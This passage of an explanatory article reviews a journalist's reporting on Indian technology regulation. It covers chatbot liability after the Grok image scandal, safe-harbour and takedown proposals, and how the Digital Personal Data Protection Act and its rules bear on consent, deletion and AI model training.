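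No legal action seems to have followed, though the report that the government was considering it may still have been accurate. Officials may have spoken to reporters partly to put pressure on X.

### Who is responsible for what a chatbot makes?

According to Business Standard's summary of the 10 January article, Grok risked being barred "like any other content-generating account on X". This treats the chatbot as a user. If it is one, X only carries its posts and safe harbour can apply as usual. But Grok's maker, xAI, is also X's parent company, so the chatbot and the platform belong to the same business.

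ThePrint's *AI regulation gets trickier with Grok* explains that before generative AI, an online content business was either an intermediary or a publisher that created its own content. Grok doesn't fit either description well, because a user requests the picture but the company's software draws it. Velamakanni's account of training makes it harder to call such a company a passive carrier, since the company chooses the data and corrections that shape the model's output.

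The February rules deal with part of this problem by placing duties on intermediaries that offer tools for making synthetic content. They would cover the explicit images from January 2026 but not the swearing from March 2025, because the final definition leaves out text. But like the March 2024 advisory, they rely on the threat of losing safe harbour, which the maker of an image generator may never have had.

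Several lawyers concluded from the scandal that India needs a law written for AI. Rahul Mehta, whom Aryan quoted on 11 January, called for targeted legislation or additions to existing law, according to King Stubb & Kasiva's *Rahul Mehta Highlights Urgent Need for AI-Specific Regulations in India* (2026). He reasoned that systems that learn without direct human intervention raise new questions about accountability and liability. In JSA's *Grok misuse shows weak AI guardrails; experts call for tougher penalties* (2026), Akshaya Suresh asks more specifically that AI systems screen users' requests and block unlawful ones. In Asianet Newsable's *India needs a dedicated law on AI*, Pavan Duggal, a cyber law specialist, goes furthest and calls the IT Act "thoroughly inadequate" for AI.

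Policy Circle's *Grok episode* takes the opposite view, that the government should enforce existing law against misuse because a new statute could slow down startups. The IT Act already makes it a crime to publish sexually explicit material online, with prison terms of up to seven years for the worst cases. If an AI company isn't an intermediary, it has no safe harbour, so ordinary law applies to it in full.

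But those offences were written for people who publish things, and it is unclear whether a company "publishes" an image when its model makes one at a user's request. The Grok case didn't settle the question because X gave way before any court had to decide it. Tech Policy Press adds that MeitY relied almost entirely on the rules for intermediaries and opened no separate inquiry into Grok as an AI system. A new law could let a regulator examine a model's safeguards, which would be useful even if the existing offences turned out to be adequate.

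### His forecasts on takedowns and safe harbour

Aryan's forecast of mandatory labels came true four months later. A month after making it, he reported that the government was likely to amend the IT Rules to curb obscene, defamatory and misleading content, with stricter content ratings and penalties. The February rules shortened the deadline for removing unlawful content, but SCC Online's summary of them includes no ratings system, so this second forecast was at best partly right.

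The government has not introduced a one-hour takedown limit. Aryan reported on 24 March 2026 that it might cut the limit from three hours to one, but his article also quoted an official as saying that there were "no immediate plans" and that any change would depend on how well platforms coped with three hours. (In one place, the reprint also gives the limit for removing intimate images as one hour, but it is two.) PSA Legal's account of the changes that MeitY proposed over the following month does not include a one-hour limit.

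The plan to give more ministries blocking powers is still pending. Aryan reported on 18 March that the ministries of home affairs, defence, external affairs, and information and broadcasting might get the power to issue emergency blocking orders under section 69A of the IT Act. They currently have to send such requests through MeitY. Any ministry can already send platforms a takedown notice under section 79, but ignoring a notice puts safe harbour at risk, while ignoring a section 69A order can mean up to seven years in prison.

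The Wire's *Soon Several Ministries Could Get Power to Issue Content Blocking Orders* notes that The Indian Express reported the same plan, so Aryan's sources were probably right that officials were discussing it. They were less reliable on timing. One told him a decision was likely soon, but Millennium Post's *Govt mulls authorising more ministries to issue content takedown orders* reported that officials had set no timeline. More than eight months later, the government does not seem to have made the change.

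On 30 March, the government proposed draft rules that would extend the information and broadcasting ministry's oversight to news and current affairs posted by ordinary users as well as by publishers. Aryan covered the proposal the same day. Human Rights Watch's *India Proposed Rules to Expand Online Censorship* (2026) warns that people who merely comment on current affairs would have to follow a government code of ethics.

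Aryan's most far-reaching forecast is also pending. In Business Standard's *Govt weighs removing 'blanket protection' for social media platforms* (2026), he reported on 4 November that platforms might lose safe harbour if they use algorithms to rank, promote or suppress users' posts. A senior official argued that such a platform is "no longer just a pipeline". Messaging services that only deliver messages from one person to another would keep their protection. SFLC.in (2026), a digital rights group, cites an Indian Express report of the same discussions, which also covered requiring platforms to give advance notice of product changes.

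Aryan's article explains that the protection already comes with conditions, so "blanket" is a misleading word for it. The official has a point that choosing what millions of people see is different from carrying a message. But almost every large social network ranks posts, so the exception would cover nearly the whole industry. It could also conflict with the February rules, which require platforms to use automated tools against unlawful content. A platform that followed those rules would be using an algorithm to suppress posts, and Parliament would have to make clear that it would not lose its protection for doing so.

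MeitY enforces its rules on labels and takedowns largely by threatening to remove a platform's safe harbour. That threat would not work on a platform that had already lost it. The platform would face lawsuits over users' posts, but the ministry would need fines or some other penalty to enforce a rule about labels.

Officials told Aryan that the discussions were preliminary and that the change would need consultations and an amendment to the IT Act, so unsurprisingly nothing has followed in a month. In the same article, he reported that people would get a way to ask platforms directly to remove deepfakes and intimate images of themselves. An official said that most such removals now require a police complaint or a court order. The February rules already let users complain directly to a platform about sexual images, impersonation and morphed pictures, and give it two hours to act. The new mechanism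 might make complaining easier or cover more kinds of deepfake, but Aryan doesn't mention the existing right or explain what would change.

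## How has he covered the data protection law, and what does it mean for training AI?

The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023 (the DPDP Act) covers some of the data used to train AI, because companies often train it on records about real people. Aryan followed the rules under this Act from draft to publication. On 15 November 2025, just after MeitY issued the final version, he and his colleague Ajinkya Kawale reported on how the rules would affect AI training.

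India spent more than a decade developing its data protection law. Rediff's *No Digital Data Protection Act Change Likely* (2025), a reprint of one of Aryan's reports, traces the effort back to an expert group in 2011. A second committee followed in 2017, and the government introduced a bill in 2019. According to PRS Legislative Research's *Joint Parliamentary Committee Report Summary*, the committee that examined the bill reported in December 2021 and wanted the law to cover non-personal data too. Vaishnaw withdrew the bill in 2022, promising a simpler one. Parliament passed the DPDP Act in August 2023, but companies waited two more years for the rules.

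### What the rules require

The Act applies to any "data fiduciary", meaning an organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. To process that data, the organisation needs either the person's consent or one of a short list of other grounds. Consent must be free, specific, informed, unconditional and unambiguous, as IAPP explains, and can cover only the data necessary for the stated purpose.

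MeitY's *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* (2025) set out procedures for this. A company must give people a notice they can understand on its own, listing the data it wants and what it will do with them. Withdrawing consent must be about as easy as giving it. People will also be able to use a consent manager, a registered service for managing the consents they have given to different companies.

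Large online shops, gaming companies and social networks must delete the data of anyone who has been inactive for three years, after giving at least 48 hours' warning. Mathrubhumi's *Data protection rules notified* gives the threshold as two crore (20 million) registered users in India for online shops and fifty lakh (5 million) for gaming companies.

But every data fiduciary must also keep personal data and processing logs for at least a year, partly so that the government can obtain them for purposes such as national security. Bar and Bench calls this the one real change from the January 2025 draft.

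The rules take effect in three stages. Those that set up the Data Protection Board, which will enforce the Act, took effect in November 2025. Consent managers could apply to register a year later. The duties that matter most to companies, including notices, security and deletion, begin on 13 May 2027.

The second stage already faces a problem because the board that must approve consent managers has no members. MeitY invited applications for a chairperson and four members in May 2026, but an official said it had not finalised the appointments by 14 November, according to Hindustan Times' *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members* (2026).

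### A bank, a model and one customer

In *Training AI models using data may need a rethink*, Kawale and Aryan (2025) reported that companies would have to remove training data they had no consent to use. They wrote that retraining a model could be expensive, but industry experts said that a company could delete the data used to train a finished model without affecting the model's efficiency.

Suppose a million customers agree to let a bank use their records to train a model that predicts which borrowers will fall behind on their loans. The bank trains the model in June 2027. In September, one of the customers withdraws her consent for training but keeps her account.

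Under section 6 of the Act, the bank must stop using her record for training, and make its contractors stop, within a reasonable time. Under section 8, it must erase the data unless another law requires it to keep it. The bank can keep her ordinary account records because it needs them to run the account and banking law requires it to keep many of them for years.

The hardest part of deleting a customer's data may be finding every copy used in training. Ashok Hariharan, chief executive of the identity-verification company IDfy, told Kawale and Aryan that user data often remain in the version-controlled systems that developers use during training. These systems save earlier versions of a file, so an engineer who removes a customer's data from the latest version leaves them in all the older ones. Hariharan considers this a bigger problem than the trained model. The problem is real, though IDfy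 also sells consent-management software and so benefits commercially when companies worry about stored data.

The one-year retention rule complicates Hariharan's advice to delete data on time. In MeitY's example, an e-book seller must keep a buyer's order details for a year even if she deletes her account. The bank processed the customer's record in June 2027, so it probably has to keep some version of the record until June 2028, though it can't train on it again. MeitY doesn't explain whether the bank must keep the training copy or just the original record and a log of the training.

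Deleting the customer's record doesn't remove its influence on the model. Training adjusts the model's parameters slightly in response to the records, and the finished model scores new borrowers with those parameters, without using the customer's file.

The experts are therefore right that deleting her data doesn't change such a model's performance, but for the same reason, deletion doesn't undo what the model learned from her. Their claim would be wrong for a system that looks up stored records each time it answers a question, as many company chatbots do, because deleting a record there changes the answers immediately.

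The claim is also little help in predicting how the next model would perform. One missing record in a million would make no measurable difference. But if a fifth of customers withdrew, and those with poor repayment histories were the most likely to do so, the bank's next model would learn from too few bad loans and might underestimate the risk.

The bank could remove the customer's influence completely by retraining the model without her record. That is cheap for a small loan model, which a bank would update regularly anyway, but it could cost millions of dollars for a large language model. A developer can reduce the cost by dividing the data into parts and training a separate model on each, so that only one needs retraining, but the combined system is often less accurate. Other methods alter the finished model to make it behave as if it had never been trained on the record, though it is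 hard to prove that they have worked.

### Does the bank have to retrain?

The DPDP Act doesn't mention trained models. Under Section 6, withdrawing consent does not make earlier processing unlawful, so the bank can argue that it may keep a model it trained while it had the customer's permission.

The customer's best reply depends on what the model contains. The Act defines personal data as any data about a person who can be identified from it. Nobody could recover her details from a loan model with a few hundred parameters. But language models have sometimes repeated text from their training data, so if the bank had trained a chatbot on customers' emails, the chatbot might give her phone number to a stranger. The bank would then arguably still be holding her data in a different form.

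A sensible reading of the law would let the bank keep the loan model and require it to fix or retrain the chatbot. The Data Protection Board will probably have to decide this first. It can impose a penalty of up to 50 crore rupees for a breach of this general kind.

The data protection law allows some uses of personal data without consent. The International Bar Association's *Building AI strategies according to India's new data framework* gives the example of someone who types a prompt into an AI service. The company doesn't need consent to answer the prompt, because the user supplied the data for that purpose. It would probably need consent to train its next model on the same prompt, because that is a different purpose.

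### Data from the open web

Many AI developers collected their training data from public websites, so they have never dealt with the people in it. In *Data privacy considerations surrounding AI use in India*, Dhanoa reads the Act as covering personal data that companies use to train AI. Lawyers disagree about whether that includes data anyone can see online. A guide from the legal directory Chambers suggests that training on public datasets may fall outside the Act, while the law firm Khurana & Khurana argues that a person's expectations and the original context still matter.

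Section 3 partly supports Chambers. It contains no test of expectations, and its example of exempt data is what a blogger reveals about herself on social media. However, it exempts data only if the person they describe made them public or someone else was legally required to publish them. The exemption covers a photo she posts, but not the same photo posted by a friend or her address in a leaked database. A program that copies millions of pages cannot reliably tell which data are exempt.

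The industry body IAMAI asked the government to remove the barriers to training on public data. Inc42's *IAMAI Flags Concerns Over DPDP Act Clause Impacting AI Model Training* reports that IAMAI also wanted a temporary exemption for personal data used only to develop AI models. MeitY did not include this exemption in the final rules. In December 2025, policy experts still called the requirements extremely difficult to apply to mixed web datasets, according to Storyboard18's *India's DPDP rollout still leaves AI training and bias in a legal* (2025).

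Developers could try to rely on the Act's exemption for research and statistics, which applies if they don't use the data to make decisions about particular people. Khurana & Khurana consider it unsettled whether this covers commercial training. If it did, most developers might be able to avoid the consent requirement, since almost any AI company can describe its work as research.

### Checking the forecasts

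Aryan's most detailed forecast about the rules came on 31 March 2025. Aryan and Mookerji, in *No change likely in DPDP rules on data storage, cross-border data transfers*, reported that the government would probably keep its draft restrictions on sending data abroad, despite objections from large technology companies and talks with American trade officials. The article contained several other predictions that are now easy to check:

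| What officials expected in March 2025 | What followed |
|---|---|
| No change on storage and transfers abroad | MeitY kept the restrictions |
| Final rules in six to eight weeks | MeitY issued them after about 32 weeks |
| Up to two years for the rules to take full effect | 18 months |
| A security rule with four or five parts instead of seven | It still has seven |
| Small changes to consent for children and disabled people | MeitY moved disabled people into a separate rule |

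The main forecast was right. Storyboard18's *DPDP's final rules likely in 8 weeks* (2025) reported that, a few days later, Krishnan publicly gave the same estimate of six to eight weeks, so the missed date was not Aryan's mistake.

The rules let the government, on the advice of a committee it appoints, name kinds of personal data that the largest companies may not send out of India. An official insisted to Aryan that the rules do not mention "data localisation", which means requiring companies to store data inside the country. That is literally true, but the restriction has the same effect for the kinds of data the government names.

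The article also overstates a second restriction, describing the draft as barring companies from giving Indians' data to foreign governments. The clause it quotes only requires companies to follow whatever conditions the Indian government sets for such sharing, so the sharing is allowed unless the government prohibits it.

His June 2025 forecast was less accurate. In *Bundled consent may end as Meity plans stricter rules*, Aryan (2025) reported that the rules were likely to stop companies from letting users agree to every purpose at once. The final rules require an itemised notice but do not forbid an "agree to all" button. Bundling may still be risky, but that is because the Act, which Parliament passed two years earlier, requires consent to be specific and limited to necessary data.

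Officials may have been thinking of a different document, the blueprint for consent management software that MeitY published that same month. JSA's *Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology releases blueprint for consent management* (2025) describes it as a non-binding technical reference. The article's subheading, which said companies might have to keep detailed metadata, proved more accurate. Five months later MeitY added the duty to keep traffic data and logs for a year, although Aryan's sources may have meant only records of consent.

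### What happened to the 12-month deadline?

On 23 January, Aryan (2026) reported in *Meity may cut compliance timeline for key DPDP rules* that MeitY was likely to cut the compliance period from 18 months to 12 for certain provisions, and only for "significant data fiduciaries". This category has extra duties, and he expected it to include Meta, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and most major financial institutions.

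The proposal was real, and Srivastava (2026) reported it the same day in the rival Financial Express, in *Nov deadline for DPDP compliance*, but wrote that it applied to companies across sectors. An email from MeitY that Storyboard18 quoted also refers to data fiduciaries in general, so Aryan's version was probably too narrow. The ministry asked for comments by 4 February.

The think tank Takshashila adds that MeitY wanted some provisions to start immediately, including the government's power to demand information from companies and some exemptions from the Act, such as those for state agencies. Under this plan, the state would have gained several powers and exemptions well before people could use most of their rights.

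The cut would have moved the deadline to 13 November 2026. That date passed without the change, and five days later Aryan still gave May 2027 as the deadline in a report on the work companies had left to do. MeitY does not seem to have announced dropping the idea. It issued an order in October 2026, but India Briefing's *DPDP Order 2026 Clarifies Consent and Data Audit Requirements in India* (2026) describes the order as dealing with audits and with consent for children and disabled people.

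Aryan's sources had expected companies to resist, and one executive told him that 12 months would be very difficult for any data fiduciary in India. Companies had been asking for more than 18. They have to find every system that holds personal data and apply any withdrawal of consent in all of them, which is slow work for a bank with decades of old software. Mohan (2026), in *Finance world resets for data privacy rules, faces DPDP compliance test*, calls it one of the financial sector's toughest compliance tests.

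Some of this was probably bargaining. According to Business Standard's *SBI aims for DPDP compliance by December, ahead of May 2027 deadline* (2026), State Bank of India, the country's largest lender, has bought the software and hardware it needs and aims to comply by December 2026, only about a month after the deadline MeitY proposed. Smaller lenders have less money and fewer engineers, so they have a better case for the full 18 months.

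### Exemptions for the state, but not for the press

Critics of the Act object most to how lightly it treats the government. Ministers can exempt state agencies from the whole law on grounds such as national security and public order. Government bodies can also process data without fresh consent to provide benefits and licences, and they mostly don't have to erase it. If a welfare department rather than a bank had trained the model on the customer's records, she would have had much less power to get them deleted.

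In 2021, the parliamentary committee accepted that the state needed exemptions but warned that the government could misuse them. It recommended that any exempt agency follow a "fair, just, reasonable, and proportionate" procedure, but Parliament left those words out of the 2023 Act. Chakravarty (2026), in *The Structural Hole In India's Data Protection Law*, criticises the state's power to process data without consent.

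In 2023, Vaishnaw defended the exemptions by asking whether officials would have time to seek consent after an earthquake. They wouldn't, but a separate provision of the Act covers disasters, so his example doesn't justify a general exemption for security agencies.

The Act also changed the Right to Information Act, which citizens and reporters use to obtain government records. Scroll's *Centre notifies Digital Personal Data Protection Rules 2025* reports that the change bars the release of personal information about officials even when the public would benefit. The government responds that another section of the Right to Information Act still allows disclosure when the public interest outweighs the harm. That section remains in force, but officials now have a simpler reason to refuse a request.

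News publishers want an exemption for journalism, which was in the 2019 bill but is not in the 2023 Act. In October 2026, Vaishnaw said the government had no intention of restricting press freedom and invited editors to discuss their concerns, according to Hindustan Times' *Vaishnaw seeks open discussions with editors on DPDP concerns* (2026). Government sources went further, saying that journalists and newsrooms are not data fiduciaries, according to The Hitavada's *Newsrooms, journalists not covered under DPDP Act, say Govt sources* (2026).

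That is hard to reconcile with the definition. A newspaper that keeps a file on a minister's property deals decides why and how to process personal data, just as a bank does. If it needed the minister's consent, it could hardly investigate. The sources also said the government was "very open-minded" about amending the law. Until it does, publishers have only an assurance from unnamed officials, which would not bind the Data Protection Board or a court.
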